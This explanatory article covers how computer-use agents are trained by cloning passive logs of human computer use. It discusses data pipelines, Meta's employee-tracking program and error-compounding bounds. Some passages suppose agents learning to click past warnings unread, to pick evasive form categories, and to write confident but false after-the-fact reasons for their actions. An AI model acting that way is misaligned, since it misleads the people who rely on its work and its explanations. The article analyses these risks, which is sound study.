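# What AI agents learn when they are cloned from passive logs of human computer use

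## Behavioral cloning and the logs it learns from

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Developers build these agents partly through behavioral cloning, in which they record people using computers and train a neural network to predict, at each moment, what the person did next. This method doesn't require scoring the network's work or having it practice in the software.

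Some of the recordings come from people paid to demonstrate tasks, and others come from staff doing their ordinary jobs. The second kind are called passive logs, and they consist of telemetry (clicks, keystrokes, window changes and screenshots) that a program collects automatically. Passive logs are cheap because the work would have happened anyway, and they show how people really use computers, but nobody made them to teach anything. An agent cloned from them may well become good at using menus and forms. It is harder to predict what else the agent will learn, because the training depends only on what people did and not on why they did it.

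### Policies, observations and rollouts

An observation is the information the agent has at a given moment, and an action is one thing it does in response. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) use a typical setup in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. The agent receives a screenshot and a written instruction that stays the same for the whole task, and it responds by clicking, typing, scrolling or dragging.

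The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from an observation. In practice it is a neural network that gives every possible action a probability, written π(a|o) for action a and observation o. A rollout is one run in which the trained agent acts on its own. The agent observes the screen and samples an action from its policy, the software responds, and the changed screen becomes the next observation.

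In cloning, the network trains only on screens that a person's actions produced, with no rollouts of its own. If it would have clicked the wrong button at step three, step four still shows the screen the person reached by clicking the right one.

### The training objective

The training data is a list of N recorded pairs, each made up of an observation and the action that the person took next. Training adjusts the network to make this average as small as possible:

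L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

If the network gave the person's actual action a probability near 1, that pair adds almost nothing to the average. The penalty grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero, so the largest penalty is for ruling out an action the person took.

For example, an employee claims a taxi fare of $46.20 on an expense form, and the log contains four pairs. The probabilities below are invented to represent a half-trained policy, and the logarithms are natural.

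| Screen before the action | What the employee did | π(a\|o) | −log π(a\|o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank form | Opened the "Category" menu | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Menu open: Meals, Travel, Software, Other | Chose "Travel" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Cursor in the empty "Amount" box | Typed 46.20 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Form complete | Clicked "Submit" | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average is 1.98. If training raises the probability of "Travel" from 0.50 to 0.90, the average drops to 1.84, and the agent has learned something useful about taxis. The amount is another matter. It accounts for 87 percent of the total, and no amount of skill with forms will bring it down, because the employee read the figure off a paper receipt that never appeared on the screen. Over many such forms the network can do little better than spread its probability across plausible fares. (It could also memorize this one, which lowers the average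 and helps nobody.)

Suppose the log contains a thousand taxi claims on practically identical screens. Employees chose "Travel" in 700 of them and "Other" in 300, perhaps because "Travel" brings up an extra page of questions. If p is the probability that the policy gives to "Travel", the average loss on these claims is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. A perfectly trained policy that samples from its probabilities will therefore file 30% of such claims under "Other", matching the proportion in the log. The loss does not depend on whether the accounts department sent a claim back or whether the employee chose "Other" to avoid the questions.

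Many current agents are built on a language model and write each action as a short string of text. The penalty for an action is the sum of the penalties for the tokens in that string. Developers use the same calculation to train a chatbot to predict the next word, except that an agent's input also includes screens.

### Three kinds of recording

Developers can feed this objective from quite different sources, and the choice affects what there is to learn.

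A commissioned demonstration starts with a stated task, such as "File the taxi fare in receipt.pdf." Someone carries it out while a recorder stores the screens, the actions and the task description. The recording contains everything the objective requires, and a reviewer can check whether the demonstrator finished the job. But it leaves out most of ordinary working life. The demonstrator has no colleague interrupting, no half-remembered conversation about last month's claim, and no stake in the outcome. The collection also covers only tasks that somebody thought to commission, and demonstrators have to be paid for every hour they record.

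Screen video is far more plentiful than action logs, but it doesn't record the actions. A software tutorial shows the pixels changing and often has a narrator explaining the goal, which many logs lack. However, a viewer who sees text become bold cannot tell whether the presenter clicked a button or pressed a keyboard shortcut. Cloning from such video therefore requires first filling in the missing actions, for instance with an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the screens before and after it.

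Passive logs record actions down to the keystroke, and they include the odd and tedious jobs that no one would think to commission. But they lack task descriptions, boundaries between tasks, and labels showing whether each task succeeded.

In Sumyk and Kosovan's setup, the instruction is half of the observation. Passive logs contain no instructions, so a policy cloned from them can only learn the average behavior on a given screen, across all the purposes people had when they were looking at it. Suppose a start page has one button for new expenses and another for approving other people's. Someone who wants to file a claim clicks "New expense" 95 percent of the time, and a manager clearing a queue clicks it 2 percent of the time. If 30 percent of recorded visits come from people filing claims, the cloned policy gives that button a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.30, which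 is correct for the log as a whole but not for either kind of visitor. Showing the network the preceding few minutes of screens would help it infer the purpose, though not with certainty, and in use the agent will still have to follow instructions of a kind that its training data never contained.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented attempt to gather passive logs for this purpose took place at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In April 2026 the company told staff that it was installing software on the computers of its U.S. employees to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training AI models. The tool would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and would take occasional snapshots of the screen for context, according to a Reuters report that Carrier Management (2026) carried. Meta named the program the Model Capability Initiative, or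 MCI. (Some outlets have "Compatibility".)

*Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) summarized the internal memo's stated reason for the tracking, which was that Meta's models still had trouble with elementary things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help just by doing their daily work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* described a wider ambition, quoting a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Platformer also recalled that Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI unit, complained in 2024 that there was no existing store of valuable data for agents and that companies would have to produce it.

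There is some tension between those two aims because the cloning objective applies to every recorded action alike. An agent cloned from a log of whole working days learns how to use dropdown menus, but also which items people pick, how long they read before picking them, and what they skip. A company that wanted an agent to learn only how to use the menus could commission demonstrations of that instead.

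Meta has not published how often the tool took its "occasional" snapshots. The frequency matters because a click is recorded as a pair of coordinates, which means very little without a picture of what was under the pointer. If the tool took snapshots much less often than users clicked, a large share of the recorded actions would have had no matching observation, and Meta would have had to reconstruct one or discard the action.

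At first, employees could not opt out on a company laptop, as Bosworth told one who asked. He told others that Gmail was on the approved list, so anyone with concerns might do best to avoid personal email at work. The program excluded staff in Europe because of European privacy and labor law. Platformer reported that Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews. In the same week, the company confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which probably made employees less receptive to the program.

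Employees organized a petition. Some feared that the tool would pick up passwords, immigration documents and card numbers. Others complained of practical problems; according to DIGIT, the software drained batteries and increased internet use for some people working from home. By June 2 Meta had made some concessions. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) listed stronger privacy protections, exemptions that some staff could request, and a button that paused the recording for 30 minutes. By then the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

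Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, confirmed that the company had found a security flaw on June 18 and that a first patch had failed to close it. On June 22, an engineer posted an internal notice that databases of MCI material had been open to anyone inside the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. In *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*, a Business Insider report based on screenshots, Rollet and Dixit (2026) found that the exposed records included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta had rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe).

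Meta suspended the program that day, though a source told Reuters that collection was still running for some users in the afternoon (Quartz, 2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. It would not say how long the pause would last.

Bosworth's later account differs from the earlier reports on several points. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* covered an interview filmed in late June, in which he called the data "quite secure" and said only a handful of people could reach it. He said a researcher working "downstream" had put a transformed version of some of it in the wrong place. This is compatible with the engineer's notice if the original store stayed closed and a processed copy did not, but no one outside Meta can check. He also described the opt-out as an "infinite pause", available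 whenever an employee wanted it, whereas the reports from early June said employees could pause tracking for 30 minutes at a time. He may have meant that they could keep renewing the pause.

He gave a scientific reason for the opt-out, saying that the program was collecting too much of the same thing and that variety matters far more to a model than volume. He has a point about volume. The training objective averages over all examples equally, so unless the developer removes duplicates first, ten thousand near-identical glances at a calendar count ten thousand times and a rare, difficult reconciliation counts once. But why letting people opt out would fix this is less clear. Fewer participants means less data, and the data becomes more varied only if the people who leave are the ones doing the most repetitive work. The petition seems at least as likely to have caused the change.

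As of mid-September 2026, the program was still suspended, but Meta had not cancelled it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), drawing on Business Insider, reported that the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and that participation would be optional if MCI returned. Meta has not said what it did with the recordings or whether it trained any model on them. Bosworth's remark about a researcher with transformed data suggests that someone had at least begun to process them, but it does not show that a model was trained.

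The Meta case shows that a large company wanted logs of this kind and could collect them, but not what an agent would learn from them. No one appears to have published a study that tests what goals an agent acquires from training on workplace monitoring data. Most of the relevant evidence comes from cloned policies in other domains, such as self-driving cars, robot arms and language models, and how far it applies to office software has to be argued case by case.

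### Cloning as one stage of training

Few developers of capable agents rely on cloning alone. According to Sumyk and Kosovan, they usually train an agent first to imitate human demonstrations or scripted examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the agent practices and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a higher score. Sumyk and Kosovan consider cloning effective for predicting short sequences of actions but weak on long tasks, where an agent has to notice and recover from its own errors.

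Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt that the second stage removes the faults of the first. They took an agent that already worked and gave it further practice, with a separate AI model judging from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Success rose from 28 to 43 percent on OSWorld, a set of test tasks on a Linux desktop, and from 8 to 20 percent on the macOS equivalent. But apart from a discount that favored shorter runs, the score did not depend on how the agent reached the final screen. An agent that had learned from people to click past a warning without reading it would not have been penalized for continuing to do so if the final screenshot was unchanged, and might have scored higher by finishing sooner.

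The first stage also matters because, in reinforcement learning of this kind, the agent finds better behavior by trying actions drawn from its current policy. If cloning leaves an action with a probability of one in a million, the agent will hardly ever try it, so training will hardly ever reinforce it. If the employees in the log never opened the expense policy before filing a claim, the agent may practice filing claims many times and still never open the expense policy.

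## How raw logs become training examples

Training requires a list of observations, each paired with the action that followed. A recorder instead produces a video or a series of screenshots, plus a stream of timestamped input events in which one click may follow a hundred reports of the pointer's position. Before training, developers write software to convert this record into pairs, and that software determines much of what the agent can learn.

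*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from an open project by the University of Hong Kong, the AI company Moonshot AI and others, documents the conversion in detail. The project's recording program runs in the background on a demonstrator's own computer. It records screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is the list of on-screen elements that software such as a screen reader uses. The project collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each, in six months and for about $32,000. These are commissioned demonstrations, but a developer with a passive log has to make the same conversion, usually with less information.

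### Grouping events and choosing a frame

The conversion begins by matching the recorded screens to the inputs by timestamp. If the screen timestamps are even a fifth of a second too early, the screen filed as "just before the click" may already show the menu that the click opened.

A typical OpenCUA task produces thousands of low-level events, and the next step is to merge them into a few meaningful actions using a set of rules. The table shows rules of this kind applied to some invented events from the taxi claim.

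| Raw events | Action in the training pair | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 140 pointer positions, with a stop over "Submit" on the way; button down, button up | Click on "Category" | The route and the stop |
| Keys 4 and 6, a three-second pause, then the point, 2 and 0 | Type "46.20" | The pause to check the receipt |
| Eleven small turns of the mouse wheel | Scroll down 11 | The speed |
| Ctrl down, C down, both up | Press Ctrl+C | Almost nothing |

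Converting raw logs into training examples removes mostly noise, such as the cursor jitter caused by a tremor in an employee's hand. But it also removes pauses and detours, which are the main evidence in a log that someone hesitated or checked something.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes NAPsack, a tool for labeling recordings of ordinary computer use. NAPsack uses timing to group neighboring events of the same type into "bursts". A burst of typing ends after half a second without a key press, or once it has lasted six seconds. A burst of clicking ends after a fifth of a second without a click. The researchers chose these thresholds by judgment and advise retuning them for other interfaces.

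The developer then has to pick the frame that goes with each action. In the last frame before a click, the pointer is already on the button, so a network trained on such frames could predict most clicks by finding the pointer. This would be useless in a rollout, where the pointer sits wherever the agent last left it. OpenCUA's software therefore goes back to the moment the pointer started moving and searches backward from there for the last visibly different frame. This creates a smaller problem when a warning pops up while the pointer is moving and the person clicks it away, because the training pair then contains a click on a warning that isn't in the frame.

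NAPsack saves one frame 75 milliseconds before each burst and one 75 milliseconds after. For a click, the earlier frame will usually show the pointer already on its target. This is harmless in NAPsack, which uses the frames to describe what happened, but a developer who reused them to train a clicking agent would reintroduce the leak.

### Encoding mouse movement

Keeping only the start and end of a pointer movement works well enough for buttons and menus, but badly for drawing, 3D modeling and other tasks where the path matters. In February 2026, Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* presented FDM-1, a model that keeps the path. It works on video at 30 frames per second and predicts how far the pointer moves in each frame.

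The pointer can move any number of pixels in a frame, which leaves too many possible outputs for efficient training. Standard Intelligence splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, divides each part by the width or height of the screen, and rounds it to one of 49 bins that get exponentially wider away from zero. Suppose the screen is 1,920 pixels wide and there are 24 bins on each side of zero, with centers spaced by a constant factor from 1 pixel to 1,920. Each center is then about 39 percent farther from zero than the one before. The bin for a two-pixel movement covers almost no other distances, while the bin for a 1,000-pixel movement covers everything from about 860 to 1,190. This imprecision matters little for long movements because the model can correct its aim in later frames.

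With every movement, FDM-1 also learns to predict where the next click will land. Standard Intelligence found that this helps to produce accurate trajectories.

### Attaching a task description

OpenCUA's demonstrators mostly chose their own tasks within a list of about 200 applications and websites, and wrote down the goal. A language model then rewrote vague goals, such as "fix the table", to be more precise and fit the recording better. This could turn a mistake into the goal, since the rewrite draws on what the person did as well as what they intended. The same model scored how well each recording matched its goal, which should catch the worst cases.

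Online tutorials have titles, which can serve as task descriptions. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way when retrieving a video to help an agent with a particular task. Passive logs have no titles. FDM-1 is trained mostly without task descriptions and learns to predict the next action from earlier frames and actions. Its training data includes transcribed speech, which the developer intends mainly for teaching the model to follow instructions later, but most actions have no transcript before them.

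Training examples also need to show when a task is finished. OpenCUA adds a final frame to every recording, paired with an action that declares the task finished. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) converted 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps, but its extracted actions, which include clicks, typing and scrolling, have nothing that marks completion. Compared with training only on human demonstrations, training on the video steps first raised an agent's overall accuracy on recorded test steps from 64.1 to 69.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy at stopping at the right moment from 58.8 to 23.7 percent. The drop is probably due to the missing completion markers, which passive logs also lack.

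### Inferring actions from video

Screen video has no event stream, so an inverse dynamics model has to infer the actions. Inferring an action is easier than cloning it because the model can also see the screens that follow. A policy predicts the action at time t from the screens up to t, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), while an inverse dynamics model estimates it from the whole clip, p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), where T is the end of the clip. If a K appears in a text box, somebody almost certainly pressed K, though that keystroke might have been hard to predict from the earlier screens.

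FDM-1 applies this idea on the largest scale so far described for computer use. Standard Intelligence first trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labeled. It then used that model to label 11 million hours of video, and trained a separate network on part of this machine-labeled video to predict the next key press, scroll or mouse movement. The company calls this network a "forward dynamics model", a term that usually refers to a model that predicts the next screen, but the network was trained by behavioral cloning.

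The labeling model starts with a blank for every action in a clip. It computes probabilities for all the blanks at once from all the frames, then fills in the blanks whose predictions have the highest confidence. It repeats this over 16 steps, using the obvious actions it has already filled in as evidence for the ambiguous ones.

Standard Intelligence's labeling model needs to look ahead to recognize actions such as copying. Pressing Cmd+C usually changes nothing on the screen, so the model can label it only once the pasted text appears, perhaps minutes later. Someone who copies a fare and then decides not to use it leaves no evidence on the screen, though an event log would have recorded the keypress. The machine-labeled corpus will therefore contain mostly copies that led to a paste, and an agent cloned from it may learn that a paste nearly always follows a copy. Passwords are even harder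 to label, since the screen shows only dots and the model can at best recover the number of characters.

FDM-1's video encoder fits about 1 hour 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, while the company says a standard vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) needs that many for one minute. The longer context should help with logs that contain no instructions. FDM-1 writes no reasoning before it acts and did not start from a language model.

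In demonstrations, FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D program Blender and found a bug in a mock banking app. After further training on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a real car around a San Francisco block with the arrow keys. Standard Intelligence has since raised $75 million, according to its *A Brief Fundraising Update*, partly to train later models in the series with far more computing power.

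Standard Intelligence also compared training on machine-labeled video with training on the contractors' recordings, running 5,000 rollouts per task at each checkpoint. The machine-labeled video gave better results on hitting targets, operating interfaces and a symbol memory test. The model trained on it also improved at typing and verbal memory, but more slowly than with contractor data. The company attributes this to noise from the labeling model and is considering a mixture of the two sources.

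The contractor run stopped early because it had begun to repeat its data, so the experiment compares many noisy machine labels with a much smaller number of clean human ones. This comparison is useful to a company deciding what to collect next, but it is less informative about how often the labels are right. It therefore doesn't show that machine labels are as good as human ones for everything but typing.

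### How accurate the inferred actions are

VideoAgentTrek uses one model to find the actions in a video and when they occur, and another to fill in details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. Lu and colleagues tested the first model on 23 hours of recordings with known inputs, and had people judge 500 of the second model's outputs on YouTube videos.

| Action | Real actions detected | Detections that were correct | Details judged correct |
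|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 88% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| Press a key or shortcut | 8% | 40% | 36% |

Overall, the detector found about 70 percent of actions and got the details right in about 66 percent of cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, fewer than half of the real actions reached the training data with correct labels. The detector did far worse on key presses. The finished corpus contains about 146,000 labeled key presses, and if the detector was no more accurate on YouTube than on the test recordings, most of them were actually something else.

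p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an openly available labeling model trained on paired Mac recordings and input logs, scores higher. Its F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, is 0.86 on 44 hand-checked clips. But p(doom) gives a similar warning that the model can miss or invent actions that leave no visible trace.

Logs of real input are clearly better than video for capturing keyboard shortcuts. Video-based labeling recovers shortcuts less well than any other input, and Meta's internal memo named them as something its models did badly.

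Whether bad labels do damage seems to depend on what comes after them. Song and colleagues labeled the actions in 53,125 tutorial videos twice, once with an inverse dynamics model that labeled 91.7 percent of test actions correctly and once with an existing computer-use agent that got 72.3 percent right on the same test. They then gave another agent further training on each set separately. Before this training, the agent completed 18.1 percent of tasks on a Windows benchmark. Its success rate rose to 24.0 percent with the better labels and fell to 12.9 percent with the worse ones.

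VideoAgentTrek's labels were no better than that, yet they raised success on OSWorld, the set of Linux desktop tasks, from 9.3 to 15.8 percent. The difference may be that Lu and colleagues followed the noisy video with a second round of training on clean human demonstrations, while Song and colleagues trained on the video labels last. The 91.7 percent calls for caution because the test actions and the model's roughly 600,000 training examples all came from an automated program clicking around live web pages, and people are less tidy.

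### NAPsack and passive recordings

Unlike the video pipelines, NAPsack is built for passive recording. It takes screenshots as someone works, splits them into chunks of 60, and has a vision-language model write a short description of each action, such as clicking the "Downloads" folder in the sidebar. It can also give the model the matching input events.

To test the descriptions, one team member recorded three ten-minute sessions, and two members prepared 354 reference descriptions. A language model then rated how similar NAPsack's output was to the references, from 0 to 1. Separately, two team members made 240 comparisons between pairs of versions, each time picking the one closer to the reference.

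| Version | Similarity score | Human win rate | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session in one prompt | 0.48 | 19.2% | 295 MB |
| Split into chunks | 0.57 | 45.4% | 295 MB |
| Chunks, frames saved only around input | 0.60 | 49.6% | 76 MB |
| The same, with input events supplied | 0.70 | 85.8% | 76 MB |

Supplying the input events raised the score from 0.60 to 0.70 and the win rate from 49.6 to 85.8 percent. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the gain to short keyboard actions, such as a single terminal command or a switch between windows. This is consistent with VideoAgentTrek's trouble with key presses.

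The test covers only one person's computer use, and the team graded its own tool. The team also made the references by correcting the best outputs from the four versions by hand, which gave some advantage to versions that supplied more of the starting text. The effect is large enough that it is probably real, but its measured size may be inaccurate.

However, the large dataset the team later built has no input events. It consists of 1.9 million phone screenshots from 20 people over four weeks in 2021, covering 1,837 hours, which NAPsack turned into 359,219 action descriptions. Without input events, these are closer to the 0.60 version than to the 0.70 one. They may be worse, since the test sessions were desktop recordings at 30 frames per second and the phone data averages one screenshot every 3.5 seconds. The team trained LongNAP on these descriptions to predict users' next actions, and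 notes that errors in them will carry through to the model's predictions.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

NAPsack's descriptions cover only what happened. OpenCUA and VideoAgentTrek also add reasoning for each action, which a language model writes after the action has been recorded. This reasoning comes before the action in the training data, so the agent learns to write out its reasoning before it acts.

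In OpenCUA, the model that writes the reasoning receives the goal, the history, the screenshots and the action, with a red marker where the person clicked, and generates reasoning that leads to that action. VideoAgentTrek prompts its model to write four to eight sentences in the first person, as though the demonstrator were thinking aloud, and to avoid hedging. This model also receives the screen after the action and up to a minute of later narration. It can therefore write confident expectations based on what happened next, and the agent learns to write such expectations before it can see the outcome.

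An employee might file a taxi fare under "Other" to avoid extra questions. A model that has to explain this click from the screenshots will probably give a plausible, respectable but false reason, such as "None of the specific categories fits a taxi fare, so I'll choose Other." This error is somewhat less likely with tutorials, because the presenter often explains the step out loud, while an office log includes no spoken explanation.

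These guesses are also a large part of what the agent learns to predict. Lu and colleagues compute the training penalty on all the text in a step, including the reasoning. A click takes a few tokens and several sentences of reasoning take a hundred or more, so most of the penalty comes from the guessed reasoning.

Developers add the reasoning anyway because it helps agents complete more tasks. Wang and colleagues found that an agent trained on plain pairs from about 27,000 recordings completed only 4.4 percent of OSWorld tasks. Their full OpenCUA recipe reached 18.5 percent with a model of similar size, but it changed several things at once. A more controlled test used the same recordings to compare an earlier, shorter style of reasoning with OpenCUA's longer style, which reviews previous steps and looks for errors. The longer style raised the success rate from 11.5 to 15.3 percent, or about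 14 more tasks out of 369. Both agents were trained with some reasoning, so this test measures the benefit of the longer style over the shorter one, not the benefit of adding reasoning at all.

In another of their tests, an agent trained with reasoning skipped it when run and wrote only a brief description of each action. Its success rate fell from 18.5 to 16.9 percent. Because the drop was small, much of the benefit of reasoning may come during training, perhaps because the added text links each click to the name and purpose of the thing clicked.

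Song and colleagues tested added reasoning without further training, by giving existing models converted tutorials as worked examples. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on OSWorld stayed at 43.9 percent with frames alone, rose to 44.4 percent when actions were added, and reached 45.5 percent when generated reasoning was added too. That last increase amounts to about four more tasks completed. The two other models they tested gained slightly more.

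These experiments don't test whether the reasons are true, since a false reason that mentions the right button may well help an agent press it. A more direct check would be to ask demonstrators right after a task why they took particular steps, and compare their answers with the generated text.

OpenCUA uses the same process to mark mistakes. Earlier projects asked demonstrators for flawless recordings, but Wang and colleagues allow errors because they argue that an agent has to learn to notice and fix them. A language model called the reflector compares the screens before and after each step and checks the action and its reasoning. If the step looks wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why, and the agent isn't trained on that step. The explanation is used to produce the reasoning for later steps, which can start by acknowledging the mistake, so the agent still trains on the correction.

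This should work for a click on the wrong menu. It is less suited to faults of judgment, because the reflector relies mainly on what changed on the screen. Choosing "Other" does what the employee intended, so it would probably pass. If an employee opens the expense policy, reads it and closes it, the form doesn't change, so the reflector might label those steps redundant. The conversion would then remove this careful check from an example that could still include the evasive choice of "Other".

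### Missing time and missing screens

The conversion also removes pauses. OpenCUA's list of possible actions includes "wait", but the action never occurs in the published breakdown of 41,428 tasks. A person who waits five seconds for a page to load appears in the data as someone who went straight from one click to the next. An agent trained on this data sees no examples of waiting, so it has to learn to wait from another source.

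Video labeling infers when an action happened from its visible effect. p(doom)'s model works at five frames per second and assigns each action to the last frame before the screen changed. If a slow program takes a second to respond to a click, the model places the click several frames too late.

FDM-1 has a related problem in use, because it was trained on videos in which the pointer responds to the mouse without delay. Standard Intelligence deals with this by keeping its test machines close to its processors and cutting the delay between screen capture and action to 11 milliseconds. A remote desktop on an office network will often be much slower, so the model might move the pointer, receive a frame that still shows it in its old position, and move it again.

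Sparse screenshots lose what happens between actions. NAPsack cut storage by about three quarters by saving frames only around input, with no loss in the quality of its descriptions, but those descriptions cover actions, which don't include reading. If someone studies a contract for four minutes without touching the mouse, the log has only a frame from before and a frame from after, and any account of what they noticed in between is a guess.

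Inverse dynamics could not have filled the gaps between Meta's occasional snapshots, since it recovers actions from screens and not screens from actions.

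## How small mistakes grow when the agent acts alone

In a rollout, the agent's actions produce the screens instead of a person's, and some of those screens follow its own mistakes.

Suppose an agent trying to claim a taxi fare clicks "Approve expenses" on the start page instead of "New expense". The log has plenty of examples of managers approving claims on the page that opens, but hardly any of people going back to file their own. The agent's most likely next action may be to approve a colleague's claim, because that is what people do on that page. If the agent types its fare into the search box instead, it may reach a screen that nobody at the company has ever seen.

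This difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts is called distribution shift. A spam filter has much less of this problem, because misjudging one message doesn't change which message arrives next.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a policy cloned from a person's steering in a driving video game. It did about as well on held-out recordings as on its training data, yet it left the road three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data fixed this. Small steering errors took the car toward the edge of the road, where the images looked unlike most of those in training, and the policy then steered worse. Software is more forgiving in one respect, because a form usually waits for the agent's next action while a car keeps moving. But mistakes in software can be harder to notice than a car heading for a ditch, because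 a claim filed under the wrong category looks much like one filed under the right one.

### Task length and the ability to undo

If an agent makes an error with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, it completes T steps without an error with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 61 percent of 50-step tasks and 13 percent of 200-step tasks finish without an error.

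Many errors do no harm if the agent undoes them in time. If it makes errors at rate ε and reverses a fraction r of them, the rate of lasting errors is ε(1 − r).

| Share of errors undone | 50-step tasks with no lasting error | 200-step tasks with no lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 13% |
| Half | 78% | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 82% |

An agent that undoes nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. However, the table assumes that the agent is as reliable after an error as before it. This may not hold under distribution shift, because an error can take the agent to screens unlike those in its training logs. If its error rate on unfamiliar screens is 20 percent per step, it will complete a five-step recovery without another error only about a third of the time.

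*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that failures concentrate in a small number of high-risk moments. Differences in risk between tasks have an even larger effect on how many tasks finish without an error. If half of all 200-step tasks had no risk of error and the other half had a 2 percent risk at each step, the average risk would still be 1 percent per step, but 51 percent of the tasks would finish without an error, compared with 13 percent if every step in every task had a 1 percent risk.

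### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a bound that doesn't require errors to be independent. Suppose each step of a task has a loss between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average rate at which the cloned policy departs from the person's action on screens the person's own work produced. Over T steps, the agent's expected total loss exceeds the person's by at most about εT², and never by more than T.

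To see why, imagine the person and the agent doing the same task side by side, on software that responds identically to both. As long as the agent makes the same choices as the person, they see the same screens and the measured error rate applies. The chance that their choices have differed by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates so far, which cannot exceed εT. In the worst case, the agent incurs the full cost of 1 at every step from the first difference onward. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most εT to the expected cost, so the total is at most εT².

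*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of this problem that is easy to calculate. If an agent errs with probability ε at each step, it makes its first error on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it wastes T − t + 1 of the task's T steps. With a 1 percent error rate, the expected waste is about 11 steps out of 50 but 114 out of 200. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the agent would make an average of 0.5 mistakes in 50 steps and 2 in 200.

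The simplest form of the bound assumes that the person always does the same thing on a given screen. Employees who file identical taxi fares under two categories break this assumption, but a similar bound holds if ε measures the distance between the person's action probabilities and the agent's. The bound is pessimistic because it also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Bagnell suggests reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can spread, rather than the length of the task. Then T is about two steps when the agent opens the wrong menu and can close it with Escape, but it may include every later step when the agent saves a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

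Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example, cloning performs perfectly after a single demonstration. They then construct harder cases in which the loss grows with the square of task length for any method that learns from a fixed number of recordings. In those cases, seeing what the expert does in one situation gives no information about any other. That assumption is pessimistic for office software, where a "Save" button works in much the same way everywhere.

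### Cloning with log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a more favorable result for log loss, the usual cloning objective. The sum of the log loss over a recording is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the whole sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits the distribution of complete runs as well as single steps.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

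D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded tasks and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the probability distribution of the agent's complete runs differs from that of the person's. If each run gets a score from 0 to 1, the agent's average score is at most D below the person's. For example, if log(|Π|/δ) were 1,000, then 200,000 recorded tasks would keep the gap within 0.1, whether the tasks took 50 steps or 500.

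This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. For a fixed number of recordings, longer tasks supply more actions to learn from, which can lower the error rate per step enough to compensate.

The guarantee requires that the set of possible policies not grow with task length, which is reasonable for an agent that uses the same network at every step. It also requires that the person's policy be in that set, which is much less likely. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it isn't, cloning with log loss can produce a policy whose squared distance from the person's grows in proportion to task length, even though a policy without this growth was available. No training objective that only sums a penalty for each step can avoid this in the worst case. A known statistical method avoids it, but takes too much computation to be practical.

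One cause they name is that the person acts on the full history while the model receives only the present state. This mismatch is likely with passive logs, because an employee remembers this morning's phone call, while an agent often keeps only its most recent screenshots. The favorable result may still hold approximately for short, self-contained jobs such as changing a setting, but it gives little reason to expect the same over a day's work.

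### Keystrokes, clicks and mouse paths

Both results also assume that the agent can choose exactly the same action as the person. This is possible for keystrokes, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys. But if the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, a network can come very close to the person's value without ever matching it. If every mismatch counts as an error, its error rate is then 100 percent, and the quadratic bound no longer limits how badly the agent can perform.

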